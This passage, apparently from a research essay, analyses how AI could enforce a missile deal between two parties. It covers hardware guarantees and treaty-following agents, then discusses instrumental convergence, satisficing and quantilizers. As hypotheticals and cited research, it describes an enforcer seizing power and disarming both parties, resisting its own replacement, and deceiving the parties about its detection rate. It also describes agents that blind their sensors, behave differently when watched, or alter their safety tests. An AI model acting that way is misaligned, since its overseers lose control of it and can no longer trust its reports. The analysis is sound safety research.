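Even if these problems were solved perfectly, A and B would face a more basic one because, as Tennenholtz notes, the computer that runs the programs does not necessarily carry out the actions they select. A's program could read B's, accept it and output "keep the deal", and A's generals could still order more missiles. The approach fits cases where the program controls whatever is at stake. Oesterheld gave Filan the example of a charity that publishes the source code of the AI system it uses to decide how much to donate to other charities.

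He also acknowledged that nobody has formally defined the robustness these programs are supposed to have. A harmless difference in the opponent's code clearly shouldn't destroy cooperation, but it is much less clear how severely to punish an opponent that defects 5 percent of the time.

### Chips that apply the rules

Suppose A and B add a second clause to their deal that limits the size of their AI training runs. A breach would happen on computer chips, so the chips themselves could prevent it. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are a proposal to put a secure processor alongside each AI chip. This processor could prove to outsiders what the chip has been doing and block prohibited work. A protective enclosure would disable the device if someone tampered with it.

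*Part III* of a report on flexHEGs (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) compares two kinds of agreement. In a verification-based agreement, the hardware only monitors compliance. A's chips produce evidence that A has kept to the limit. If A exceeds it or stops providing evidence, B has to respond by other means, most likely by abandoning the limit as well.

In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips will not run a prohibited computation. They might, for example, refuse to train a model above a certain size unless it has passed safety checks. Aarne and Petrie suggest the following way to change the rules:

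- The parties to the agreement, or the most powerful of them, act as approvers, and every approver has to sign each new set of rules.
- Each set expires after a fixed time, such as three months.
- If the approvers can't agree on a replacement, a majority can extend the current set.

A could not leave such an agreement overnight, because it could not rewrite the rules on its own chips. It could make new chips without the secure processor, but that would take time, and B might notice.

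In the missile example, the hardware lowers A's payoff from the breach itself, before any penalty. If getting around the rules lowers that payoff by k, a lone breach yields 5 − k − pF, and A does at least as well by keeping the deal when k + pF ≥ 2. If k is 1.5, the expected penalty, pF, has to be only 0.5. So A and B could use hardware to reduce the power their enforcer needs, even if the hardware alone would not be enough.

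A chip can apply only rules about things it can detect. Aarne and Petrie point out that whether a computation is malicious often depends on what someone does with the result. It would be hard for a chip to detect that it was controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone was delivering packages or bombs. They suggest leaving the harder cases to verification and people. Some useful rules, such as one requiring the leading country to share its best models, would also be hard to implement without a trusted third party acting much like an escrow holder.

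A ruleset can also fail for only one party. If A secretly discovers a flaw that frees all its chips, k falls to zero for A while B's chips still follow the rules. A could then refuse to sign any update that would release B. Under a verification-based agreement, B could drop the limit as soon as it detected the breach, so A would gain a smaller lead. Aarne and Petrie conclude that verification alone would probably be more stable, if it is enough to address the risks that led to the agreement. The main exception is when breaking the rules for even a few hours could be decisive, because B would have no time to respond.

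They are fairly optimistic that such agreements would hold. Suppose each side values winning an AI race at about 1.5 times the present balance of power, and the first to defect has at most a 75 percent chance of winning. They calculate that a 10 percent chance of catastrophe could then be enough to keep both sides in the agreement. But the margin is thin. If the present balance is worth 1 and losing is worth 0, defecting is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, before counting the harm from a catastrophe, so the agreement holds only if the parties consider a catastrophe worse than losing.

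### Binding each side's own agents

A party can launch missiles or move money without going through a special chip. But if AI agents do most of the party's work, it will need their help to cheat, and the agents could refuse.

The case for law-following AI includes an example of two AI firms, X and Y, that would like to give each other part of their future profits so that neither has to rush. Both would also adopt the same minimum safety measures. X worries that Y will build an agent whose goal is to enrich Y's shareholders. That agent could create a second agent that quietly earns money and sends it straight to the shareholders. The money would never pass through Y, so X would have trouble claiming its share. Y's agent might also corrupt the court that heard X's complaint. X can foresee all this, so it doesn't sign the deal.

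The proposed remedy is a set of additional promises. X and Y would make all their advanced agents law-following and instruct them to treat the agreement as binding. A neutral inspector, sworn to secrecy, could examine the agents and how each firm developed them. Neither firm could use AI against the other in a legal dispute unless both had equal access to it. If the agreement was ambiguous, the reading that placed more limits on the agents and their owners would apply.

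*Treaty-Following AI* describes how an agent working for a state might check its instructions against a treaty. Suppose A already has a hundred missiles and tells one of its agents to order four training rounds without engines. The agent would go through these steps before acting:

1. It looks for possible conflicts between the order and the treaty.
2. It finds the clause that limits missiles and considers whether "missile" could include a training round.
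3. If the text doesn't settle this, it consults other relevant law or the rulings of an arbitration body named in the treaty, and ranks the possible readings.
4. It estimates how likely the order is to be a breach and compares that with the level of legal risk the treaty accepts.
5. If the risk is too high, it refuses and may suggest an alternative. Otherwise it can place the order.

The accepted level of risk would have to be very low. If it were 5 percent per order and the agent placed twenty unrelated orders, each at that limit, the chance of at least one breach would be about 64 percent.

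The agent interprets the treaty first, but its interpretation need not be final. It could use the standard rules of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which give words their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. A and B could also write their own rules of interpretation and appoint arbitrators. *Treaty-Following AI* favours leaving final authority with independent human experts.

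Current AI systems are already fairly good at some of this work. In a 2025 moot court competition on international law, written arguments produced by AI received average to superior scores from judges who did not know where they came from. The judges praised their organisation and clarity but found the legal analysis weaker. *Treaty-Following AI* concedes that today's agents are probably too unreliable to use in this way, and several of the problems it lists are particularly bad for a treaty between rivals:

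- **Bias towards the owner.** Developers often train AI systems on human approval, which can teach them to say what their users want to hear. A's agents might conclude that training rounds don't count as missiles while B's conclude that they do.
- **Misleading explanations.** The reasoning an AI system writes out may not be how it reached its answer. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that AI systems could describe the correct method for identifying a rule of customary international law, but hadn't used it to reach their own answers.
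- **Behaviour under observation.** An agent might follow the treaty during tests and break it when nobody is watching. If it is good enough at legal argument, human reviewers may not be able to tell its excuses from sound reasoning.

One response is that A and B don't need to know how an agent reasons. They could test it on hard cases until both are satisfied with its answers, much as people assess a human judge by the consistency of her rulings. This seems reasonable for the cases they think to test.

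A could also get around a treaty-following agent in simpler ways. If the treaty covers only the army's agents, A could use another ministry's agents or have people order the missiles. Refusing orders also doesn't get rid of missiles A already has. If the treaty requires A to destroy twenty of them, an agent that only declines illegal orders can do nothing while the deadline passes. The treaty would have to require the agents to act, which would make them more like enforcers.

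Treaty-following agents raise k in the arithmetic above, because A has to find another way to do the work they refuse. The size of the increase depends on how much A relies on them. Without the agents' help, a secret missile programme would be very difficult for a country that has handed them most of its military planning and logistics, but only slightly harder for one that still has plenty of willing officers and engineers.

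Spreading the constraint across many agents makes a total failure less likely, but it also raises the chance that at least one agent fails. Suppose A has 1,000 agents, and each has a 0.1 percent chance of helping with a breach when A asks it to. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one helps is about 63 percent. One agent may not be able to build a missile, so the deal could survive. A single enforcer with the same failure rate would have only a 0.1 percent chance of failing, but if it did, there might be nothing left to stop the breach. Having many agents also helps less if they are all copies of one model, because an argument that persuades one will probably persuade the rest.

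Unlike treaty-following agents, an enforcer would also act against breaches that didn't involve it, so A and B would have to give it power of its own.

### What the text leaves out

All of these methods require A and B to define a breach in advance. The economists Oliver Hart and John Moore developed much of the theory of contracts that leave this open. Parties can't foresee everything, and describing every case they do foresee would take too long. Sometimes both know a fact that neither can prove in court. For example, B may have learned from a spy that A has hidden missiles, but can't present the evidence without exposing the spy.

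When the contract doesn't cover a case, the outcome depends on who has the right to decide. Economists call that right residual control. The parties can also renegotiate, but by then one of them usually has the stronger position. For example, ten years after signing, A might build thousands of cheap drones that can carry the same warheads as its missiles. If B asked for an amendment to include drones, A would refuse because it benefits from the gap.

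Each method above leaves someone with residual control, whether or not the parties intended it. When the DAO failed, the people running the Ethereum network had that control. Under Aarne and Petrie's rules for chips, any approver can block a change, so whoever benefits from a gap can keep it open. With treaty-following agents, the arbitrators have control if the treaty names any, and otherwise each side's agents decide for themselves. If nobody can change a smart contract, control goes to whichever party benefits from what the code does.

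A longer agreement would leave fewer gaps. AI agents can read far more text than human officials, so A and B could write separate rules for every base, every type of weapon and many possible inventions. But *Treaty-Following AI* acknowledges that states may lack the time or the will to negotiate so much detail, and that extra clauses can create new ambiguities and contradictions.

They could also agree to apply the stricter reading in ambiguous cases, as in the profit-sharing example. The four training rounds would then count as missiles. This rule works less well when being strict with one party releases the other. Suppose the agreement is unclear about whether Y's safety tests are thorough enough. The stricter reading puts Y in breach, which might free X from sharing its profits. The rule doesn't settle such a case, because each reading limits one party and not the other.

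People fill most gaps in a contract without noticing. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, who have applied the theory of incomplete contracts to AI, describe a robot rewarded only for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase stands in its path, the robot has no reason to go around it. A human worker whose contract mentions only boxes would still go around the vase, because she knows what her employer would object to and how to behave lawfully and decently. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that AI systems will need some way to draw on the same background.

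A fixed program can't decide what an agreement requires in cases its text doesn't cover. The DAO's code could not recognise that the investors did not intend a member to collect the same share repeatedly, although almost any human treasurer would have stopped the payments. A capable AI system might have stopped them too. But if A and B give such a system the right to decide what their treaty means in cases the text doesn't cover, they give it residual control over their missiles, and how it uses that control will depend on its goals.

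## Would an agent that wanted only to enforce a deal act narrowly?

Suppose A and B give a capable AI system the job of enforcing their missile limit, and its only goal is to maximise the probability that neither side breaches the limit in the next thirty years. It doesn't favour either side and doesn't value power for its own sake. It could watch the silos and penalise offenders, as the parties intended, which gives a 0.95 probability of thirty years without a breach. Or it could destroy both sides' missiles and seize the factories that make them, which gives 0.999. The second plan has the higher probability, so the enforcer disarms A and B.

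The enforcer has understood the agreement correctly. A side with no missiles is within the limit of a hundred, and the enforcer's own attack isn't a breach, because only a party can commit one. A and B would probably have been happy with a 0.95 probability of no breach, or a risk of about 0.17 percent a year. But the enforcer's goal doesn't include their safety from other countries, their independence or the lives of the soldiers guarding the silos, so it will sacrifice all of these to raise that probability by another 0.049. It might even eliminate A and B as states, since a state that no longer exists can't break an agreement.

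### What follows from the wording

A and B could try to prevent this by rewording the goal. Each change removes one kind of overreach, but it often leaves or creates another.

The enforcer disarms A and B because its goal requires only that no breach occurs, and they can't commit one without weapons. A and B could add that the enforcer must leave each side's permitted missiles and factories alone. The enforcer could still get above 0.95 by taking over both sides' military communications, or by installing leaders who would never want a 101st missile. A and B would have to think of each such method before the enforcer did, and forbid it.

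An enforcer would also have a reason to gather far more power than A and B expected, because nothing in its goal limits the penalty. In the payoff example, a penalty of 3 is enough when the detection rate is 0.8. But at some point in thirty years, one side might have a leader who would gain 100 from a breach instead of 2. Deterring that leader would take a penalty of 125, about forty times as large, and the enforcer would want to have it ready even if such a leader was unlikely. A and B could instead fix the penalty at 3 and give the enforcer the goal of imposing it on every offender. The enforcer would then have no use for a larger threat, but it would still have a reason to become stronger than both of them, because it would have to impose the penalty even on a party that fought back.

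Suppose that in year ten the parties want to switch to a cheaper program, which would lower the probability of thirty years without a breach from 0.95 to 0.90. The enforcer has a reason to stop the switch, because its goal covers all thirty years, whoever does the enforcing. If the goal covered only breaches during its own service, its successor's performance wouldn't matter to it. But its best plan would then be to shut down on the first day, before anyone could commit a breach. Designing a system that neither resists shutdown nor seeks it is itself a hard problem.

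The parties might also want to change the deal. If a third state starts to arm, A and B might agree to raise the limit from 100 to 150 missiles each. If the enforcer's goal defines a breach by the original text, every missile over 100 is still a breach, so the enforcer has a reason to block the talks. Defining a breach by the agreement as amended removes that reason, but it gives the enforcer a reason to promote bad amendments. It could prevent breaches by getting the limit raised to a million missiles, which nobody would exceed, or by getting A and B to cancel the agreement, which would leave nothing to breach.

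Finally, the goal could refer to the breaches that occur or only to those the enforcer records. If only recorded breaches count, the enforcer can get a perfect score by turning off its satellites or by ruling that nothing it sees is a missile. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a simple agent that learned to put a bucket over its head after its designers rewarded it for minimising the number of dry tomatoes it could see.

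Defining the goal in terms of actual breaches removes the enforcer's reason to stop looking, because a hidden missile still counts as a breach. But the enforcer would still have a reason to mislead the parties. If it detected 75% of breaches, it could deter the parties better by convincing them that it detected 99%. Rewarding the enforcer for each breach it punishes would probably be worse, because it could then gain by provoking breaches.

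### Why power helps with so many goals

This is an instance of a general argument that Stephen Omohundro made in 2008 and Nick Bostrom developed in 2012. Bostrom's *instrumental convergence* thesis is that some things would help an agent achieve almost any final goal in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed survival, keeping the same goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Even a system whose only goal was to calculate the digits of pi would have a reason to acquire computers and to remove anyone who might turn it off.

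Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this argument into mathematics. They used Markov decision processes, models in which an agent moves between states and receives a reward that depends on the state it is in. A policy tells the agent what to do in each state, and an optimal policy earns the most reward over time. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much future rewards count. They defined the agent's power in a state s as

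Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the total discounted reward an optimal policy earns starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for being there at the start, which the agent can't influence. E is an average over the reward functions the agent might have, and the fraction converts the total into an amount per step. Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one random reward. If the agent can either stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there, its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two random rewards.

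Turner and his co-authors proved that when the environment has certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. Here "most" means most of the versions produced by taking any one reward function and shuffling its rewards among the states in every possible way.

For example, suppose an agent can end up permanently in one of three states: shut down, guarding silos or running factories. Three different rewards can be assigned to these states in six ways, and shutdown gets the highest reward in only two. In the other four, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward avoids shutdown. With a hundred possible final states instead of three, it avoids shutdown in 99 percent of the assignments. Similarly, most reward functions make it optimal not to die immediately in the video game Pac-Man, even though few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

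The proofs assume a finite number of states, an agent that always knows which state it is in, and an optimal policy. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) relaxes the last assumption with a theorem about policies within a small margin of optimal. Turner and colleagues conjecture but don't prove that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also acknowledge that developers usually try to specify a good reward function, so a count of all possible reward functions may not be a good guide.

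Thorstad shows how much the count depends on how one describes the states. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland had 200 states and there were 99 others, the agent would go to Dreamland under about two thirds of the assignments. If a sensible agent would see little difference between Dreamland and shutdown, as one could reply, then the number of states is also weak evidence about whether it would avoid shutdown.

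He also objects that an agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. A man who helps an old woman across the street could have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her instead. Most ways of shuffling his values over those outcomes would make him a criminal, but this doesn't mean he nearly became one.

These objections seem strong against the claim that the theorems predict how real AI systems will behave. They matter less for the enforcer because A and B chose its goal rather than drawing it at random, and the comparison of 0.999 with 0.95 doesn't depend on what other goals would favour. The theorems would matter more if the enforcer had acquired some unknown goal in training.

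### Useful things an agent might not pursue

Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that an agent won't necessarily pursue power even if power would be useful to it. Being a billionaire would help many people achieve their goals, but most of them don't try to become one because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail. If a system's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, acquiring resources first would be irrational because it would delay the delivery. Inspecting twenty silos by Friday is a similar task, but an enforcer that must prevent breaches for thirty years has much more time for early investments in power to pay off.

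Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia with randomly chosen desires and asks which choices she would be more likely than chance to make. He finds that she would be biased towards choices that leave less to luck, preserve her desires and give her more options later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources.

The enforcer's attempt to disarm A and B could also fail. Suppose it succeeds with probability s, and failure starts a war in which both sides are certain to exceed the limit. The plan then gives a probability of 0.999s, which is better than the 0.95 from ordinary monitoring only if s is more than about 0.951. An enforcer that already expects to succeed by ordinary means therefore has little to gain from trying to disarm them. But if ordinary monitoring gave only 0.6, a 61 percent chance of disarming them would be enough to make the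 attempt the better plan. So the enforcer has most reason to overreach when A and B are most tempted to cheat and therefore most need an enforcer.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a modest version of instrumental convergence. He treats power as the range of probability distributions over outcomes that an agent can bring about. If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. Usually, though, each position offers something the other doesn't, and it may be impossible to say which gives more power without knowing what the agent wants.

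Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and an agent can choose between two abilities. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, and the second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 25 percent. In either case, the remaining outcomes are equally likely.

| | Can rule out one outcome | Can raise one outcome to 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Only one outcome is bad | 100% chance of a good outcome | 92% |
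| Only one outcome is good | 11% chance of a good outcome | 25% |

An enforcer is more like an agent that considers only a breach bad and all other outcomes equally good, so it mainly needs the ability to prevent actions by A and B that would breach the deal.

Tarsney points out that one agent's power doesn't always come at the expense of another's. If a group of friends are ordering pizza and each would accept anyone else's choice of toppings, each has complete power over the order. But an enforcer's power does come at the expense of the party it constrains. If it can stop A from building a missile, A can't build one without its permission.

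He expects instrumental convergence to be most useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. It is less useful for agents surrounded by strong rivals, because seeking power is then risky and closes off other options. Most AI systems don't start with control of any weapons. But an enforcer needs force to do its job, and that force also raises s, its chance of disarming both countries. If a treaty-bound system already ran most of both countries' infrastructure, the attempt might carry hardly any risk.

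### The values that hold people back

Thorstad gives another reason to expect restraint. He says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. So anyone arguing that AI systems are likely to disempower humanity has to show both that power would be useful to the systems and that they would care too little about everything else to hold back.

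This is a serious gap in the argument about AI systems in general, but it doesn't apply to a single-purpose enforcer. A and B give the enforcer no goal except enforcing the deal, so it lacks the values that might have stopped it from disarming them.

Thorstad also doubts that advanced systems would interpret crude goals literally. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a system that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours so it can run more medical trials. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would do this if curing cancer quickly were its sole aim. It refused and said its goal would be to save lives without causing unnecessary harm.

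An enforcer built on a language model might likewise understand that A and B never wanted it to disarm them. But a model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what it would do if it controlled weapons. Understanding what the parties wanted also wouldn't change what the enforcer does unless its goal gives weight to their wishes. If it spares their missiles because it cares about their safety, then preventing breaches is not its only goal.

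### Other assumptions in the argument

Gallow's random agent tends to preserve its desires, but Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent that abandons a goal becomes less likely to achieve it, but by then it no longer has that goal and so has no reason to pursue it. If they are right, an enforcer could rationally let the parties retrain it. It might not, though, since keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it. The argument also doesn't help when A and B want to replace the enforcer with another program, because the enforcer still has its original goal when they try to turn it off.

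Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. In the missile example, promoting the goal clearly means raising the probability that no breach occurs. An enforcer whose goal was to "uphold" the agreement would be harder to predict, because "uphold" could mean many things.

The example also assumes that the enforcer maximises. Tarsney makes a similar assumption, which he calls substantive, that his agents choose whatever gives them the highest expected utility. He is sceptical of the argument that any sufficiently optimised system will behave this way because other patterns of choice would lead it into sure losses. He also notes that an agent with a strong enough aversion to seeking power might not seek it even when doing so would help with everything else the agent wants.

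Suppose the enforcer accepts any plan that comes within 0.05 of the best one. Monitoring qualifies because it falls short by 0.049, but disarming the parties also qualifies, and nothing in the rule makes the enforcer prefer monitoring. If the margin were 0.01, only disarmament would qualify. So an enforcer that doesn't maximise might behave as A and B intended, but they couldn't rely on that without knowing how it chooses among acceptable plans.

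### Is a treaty an easier target than human values?

In their appendix, Kokotajlo and colleagues claim that a treaty is no harder a target than a company's specification. This claim has some merit. A missile limit with definitions and inspection rules might run to fifty pages, whereas nobody has written down everything that people value. A treaty is also easier to test, because A and B can write thousands of cases in which they agree on the answer, even if they disagree about religion, property and how to run a country. For example, they can agree that 99 missiles are allowed and 101 aren't.

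But a company's specification usually covers more than one task. In *AI 2027*, the fictional company's specification combines broad rules, such as "don't break the law", with many specific instructions. A missile treaty mostly lists what A and B must do. It probably wouldn't forbid an enforcer from killing the guards at a silo, because treaty writers expect human officials to carry out the treaty. If the treaty replaces the specification, the system loses the broad rules. If A and B keep both, the system has to follow more rules than before.

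The claim also depends on what it means to align a system to a treaty. If the system itself only has to obey the treaty, it has no reason to disarm anyone. But in the appendix, the system is also supposed to find and expose hidden data centres. If its goal is to make sure none remain, another search will nearly always help a little, and seizing every chip factory might help a lot. It then has the same incentive as the enforcer that prefers 0.999 to 0.95.

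Some treaty terms also require the enforcer to make wider value judgments. Suppose the agreement gives inspectors "reasonable" access to silos, and A keeps them waiting for six hours because of a fuel leak. To decide whether this is reasonable, the enforcer has to consider how dangerous the leak was, what A could have hidden meanwhile and how much risk to the inspectors is acceptable. If the agreement requires "good faith", the enforcer also has to judge A's motives. Leaving the phrase out might not help, because the Vienna Convention requires states to perform every treaty in good faith.

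So the enforcer needs some of the ordinary human judgement about safety, honesty and fairness that a short treaty seemed to make unnecessary. A and B may disagree about these things, which is partly why they chose a narrow target. They could replace the treaty's vague words with numbers, for example by requiring that inspectors be let in within two hours whatever the circumstances. That rule would be easier to specify and check, but if there were a real fuel leak, A would have to either send inspectors into it or be penalised for keeping them out.

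The claim in the appendix therefore seems right about the parts of a treaty that involve counting, but doubtful about the parts that require judgement. It is weakest on what the enforcer may do to prevent a breach. A and B would object to killing the guards, deposing their leaders, lying to their citizens and many other methods that neither would think to mention. A complete list would have to cover most of what A and B care about, so it would be hardly shorter than a description of their values.

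## Can the goal itself be given limits?

A and B can't list everything the enforcer must not do, but they could give it less reason to look for extreme methods. They might limit how long it works, how hard it tries or how much it may change, or leave the judging to a system that doesn't act.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a mathematical reason to doubt that better wording would be enough. The paper is about agents whose goals concern only outcomes, such as whether a breach occurs. In one example, an agent maintains the software for an electricity grid and earns reward for fewer outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator to keep passing the tests.

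Marklund and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much information about the designer's wishes a goal must contain before it is safe to optimise. The bound is roughly the information needed to pick out one safe outcome, divided by p, the chance that a capable agent could bring a given outcome about. If p is one in a million, the designer would have to describe about a million safe outcomes, on average, to include one that the agent could achieve.

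The proof assumes that the designer's opinion of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Real preferences are related, so anyone who knows that A objects to killing the guards at one silo can guess its view about the next. A second version of the theorem lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between groups, and Marklund and colleagues expect the bound to remain very large. Both versions concern highly capable agents. In this model, causing a catastrophe takes skill, so random or simple behaviour is safe. This is a reason to limit how hard the enforcer pursues its goal.

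### Short terms and fixed budgets

Douglas Reay gave two reasons why his Sheriff, a program that stops one rogue AI and then shuts down, would be safer than a program with permanent duties. The first is that its values have less time to drift from what its designers intended. If blowing up the Earth were the surest way to destroy the rogue AI, the Sheriff could easily work out that its designers wouldn't want that, even if they had never mentioned it. A program that ran for thousands of years would face much harder questions, such as whether people would like to give up their bodies and become software.

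The second reason is that the Sheriff only has to become capable enough to finish its task. A program responsible for all future rogues might alter humanity, or the way computers work, so that nobody could create another rogue.

*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) also treats drift as a danger in itself. If an agent's representation of its goal changes over a long stretch of work, the agent will misbehave even if its designers specified its values correctly.

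The missile deal lasts thirty years, but A and B could appoint a new enforcer every year and give it a goal that covers only that year's breaches. If the risk is the same every year, ordinary monitoring gives each enforcer a 99.83 percent chance of success, and disarming both sides would raise this to 99.997 percent. The thirty-year enforcer preferred disarmament if the attempt was more than about 95.1 percent likely to work. For a one-year enforcer, the attempt would have to be more than about 99.83 percent likely to work, because disarmament would raise its chance of success by much less.

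This protection disappears in a bad year. If A is preparing to break the deal, monitoring may be so likely to fail that even a risky attempt to disarm both sides looks better than continuing to monitor.

Yearly terms also create problems. An enforcer that doesn't count next year's breaches has no reason to stop A from making parts for fifty extra missiles in December, as long as A finishes none of the missiles before January. If one handover in a hundred goes wrong, the chance of at least one failure in 29 handovers is about 25 percent. If every renewal needs both sides' consent, whichever side has grown stronger can demand better terms, which is the problem with shifts in power that worried Fearon.

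A budget has similar weaknesses. An enforcer with enough money for 1,000 inspections a year couldn't build a global surveillance network, but A could exhaust the enforcer's budget by digging 2,000 decoy silos. If the enforcer's goal counts only breaches, it also gains nothing by staying within its budget, so something else, such as Reay's Gateway, would have to control the money.

### Aiming for good enough

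Herbert Simon used the word *satisficing* for behaviour that aims for a set level instead of the best possible result. A designer could apply this by capping the goal, so that a paperclip maker gains nothing from having more than nine clips. A cap wouldn't help with the missile enforcer, whose goal already has one, since thirty years either pass without a breach or they don't. The enforcer would still gain by raising the probability of no breach from 0.95 to 0.999. The limit has to apply to that probability, for example by letting the enforcer accept any plan that gives at least 0.95.

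Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that such an agent might not stay a satisficer. A maximiser always makes the choice with the highest expected score and a satisficer sometimes doesn't, so

E[score if a maximiser is in charge] ≥ E[score if a satisficer is in charge].

If a satisficer can rewrite itself, becoming a maximiser may be the easiest way to reach its target. A reader of the post gave the example of Sally, a satisficer on a game show with a target of nine paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and then ten if she turns down the nine. As a satisficer, she would accept the nine, so before the toss she expects 8.5, which is below her target. If she rewrites herself as a maximiser before the toss, she will hold out for the ten, which raises her expected number to nine and meets her target.

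The enforcer would be in Sally's position whenever ordinary monitoring fell short of 0.95. Other readers objected that a satisficer already above its target has no reason to change, though it also has no reason to stay as it is unless its designers give it a rule for choosing among acceptable plans. A satisficer could also build a maximiser to do the work, and that program might keep going after the satisficer had stopped.

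A and B might therefore require the enforcer to keep its estimate above 0.95 for the whole thirty years. One participant in the discussion objected that, under this kind of rule, the agent could blind itself as soon as the estimate was high enough, because an agent that learns nothing never has to lower its estimate.

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) tested a related failure in artificial agents whose reward works like the relief of hunger. Each agent gets reward by reducing an internal drive, so its total reward for an episode is the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. The reward is limited, but in several tasks agents still learned to get it in ways that bypassed its purpose.

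The target is also hard to choose. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) models a simple learner that repeatedly chooses among several options and compares the results with a target. If the target is too high, the learner keeps exploring. An enforcer might likewise keep trying new methods if A and B demanded 0.99 and inspections could achieve only 0.95. Disarmament is one of the few methods that would meet that target.

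A and B could also tell the enforcer to hit the target exactly. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes agents that try to make the expected value of some quantity equal to a given number. If the number were 0.95, the enforcer would reject a plan that gave 0.999. But it could toss a coin between disarmament, which gives 0.999, and a careless plan that gives 0.901, because the average is 0.95. The enforcer would also have a reason to enforce the deal less carefully if it was holding unusually well.

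*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies satisficing to language models differently, maximising one main objective while requiring the others to reach acceptable levels. A and B could maximise detection subject to minimum standards for safety and privacy, but they would again have to list everything they care about. The paper also leaves open whether such thresholds stop a system from exploiting flaws in its main objective.

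### Staying close to what people would do

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a rule that does specify how to choose among good plans. Her *quantilizer* needs a base distribution, which might give the probability that a trusted person would take each possible action. It ranks the actions by expected score, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution and picks from it at random. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) compares the result to a compromise between a human and a maximiser. If q is 1, the quantilizer imitates the person. As q approaches 0, it chooses the best action the person might conceivably take.

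For the missile deal, the base could be the decisions of experienced arms inspectors. A system could approximate a quantilizer with q = 0.01 by generating a hundred responses that such inspectors might give and using the best one.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out why this limits the damage. Let D(a) be the probability that the base takes action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer does. An action outside the top fraction gets a probability of 0. An action inside it gets D(a)/q, because dividing by q makes the probabilities add up to 1 again, and one that straddles the cut-off gets less. So for every action

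Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be the harm an action causes, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding over all actions gives

quantilizer's expected harm ≤ (1/q) × base's expected harm.

The designers don't need to know what the harm is, and the bound holds no matter how badly they wrote the score. Taylor also showed that no other rule with the same bound achieves a higher expected score.

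Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that an inspector's decision starts a war. With q = 0.01, the risk from the quantilizer is at most a hundred times as high, or one in ten thousand per decision. At one decision a day, it would make 10,000 decisions in about 27 years. The bounds for those decisions add up to 1, so they no longer limit the total risk. If each decision carried the maximum risk independently of the others, the chance of war by then would be about 63 percent, compared with about 1 percent for the inspectors.

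The guarantee can fail much sooner if the harm takes several steps. Suppose disarming A and B requires three unusual decisions, and inspectors would make each of them one time in a hundred. They would make all three one time in a million. A quantilizer that decides one step at a time with q = 0.01 might make all three with certainty. If it chose the whole plan at once with the same q, the chance would be at most one in ten thousand. But choosing a thirty-year policy all at once would require a model of how inspectors would respond to anything that might happen in that time. MIRI lists repeated games among the situations in which Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers perform poorly.

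The bound also applies to useful actions that people rarely take. If inspectors would punish a great power in only one case in a thousand, the quantilizer will do so in at most one case in ten. The expected value of a penalty of 3 is then at most 0.3, far below the 2 needed for the missile deal to hold.

Carey divides the designers' true preferences into the explicit score and a hidden part that it omits. A quantilizer has a useful guarantee only if the value of the hidden part has an upper limit. Suppose inspectors sometimes prevent a war by quietly giving A a week to correct a mistake, and the score treats this as a failure to enforce the deal. The quantilizer may never give A that week, and the bound doesn't count the wars it then fails to prevent. If the hidden part can be arbitrarily good or bad, only plain imitation has a guarantee. *When to use quantilization* adds that doing somewhat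 better than a human must be enough for the task. No inspectors have ever held two great powers to a deal by force, so the base may contain few examples of doing this well.

Carey also tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed scores. In one, a body was supposed to hop forward, but its score depended on how far it leaned. A conventional learner leaned forward and fell over. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 that learned from 3,835 human-controlled attempts did much better than the conventional learner and substantially better than plain imitation. In the other two tasks, getting a car out of a valley and playing pinball, the quantilizers beat the conventional learner but did slightly worse than imitation. The pinball result is more discouraging because pinball was the only task to which the mathematical guarantee applied.

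How to train a quantilizer at all may be an open problem. An author who proposes risk-averse AI systems called it one in a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation.

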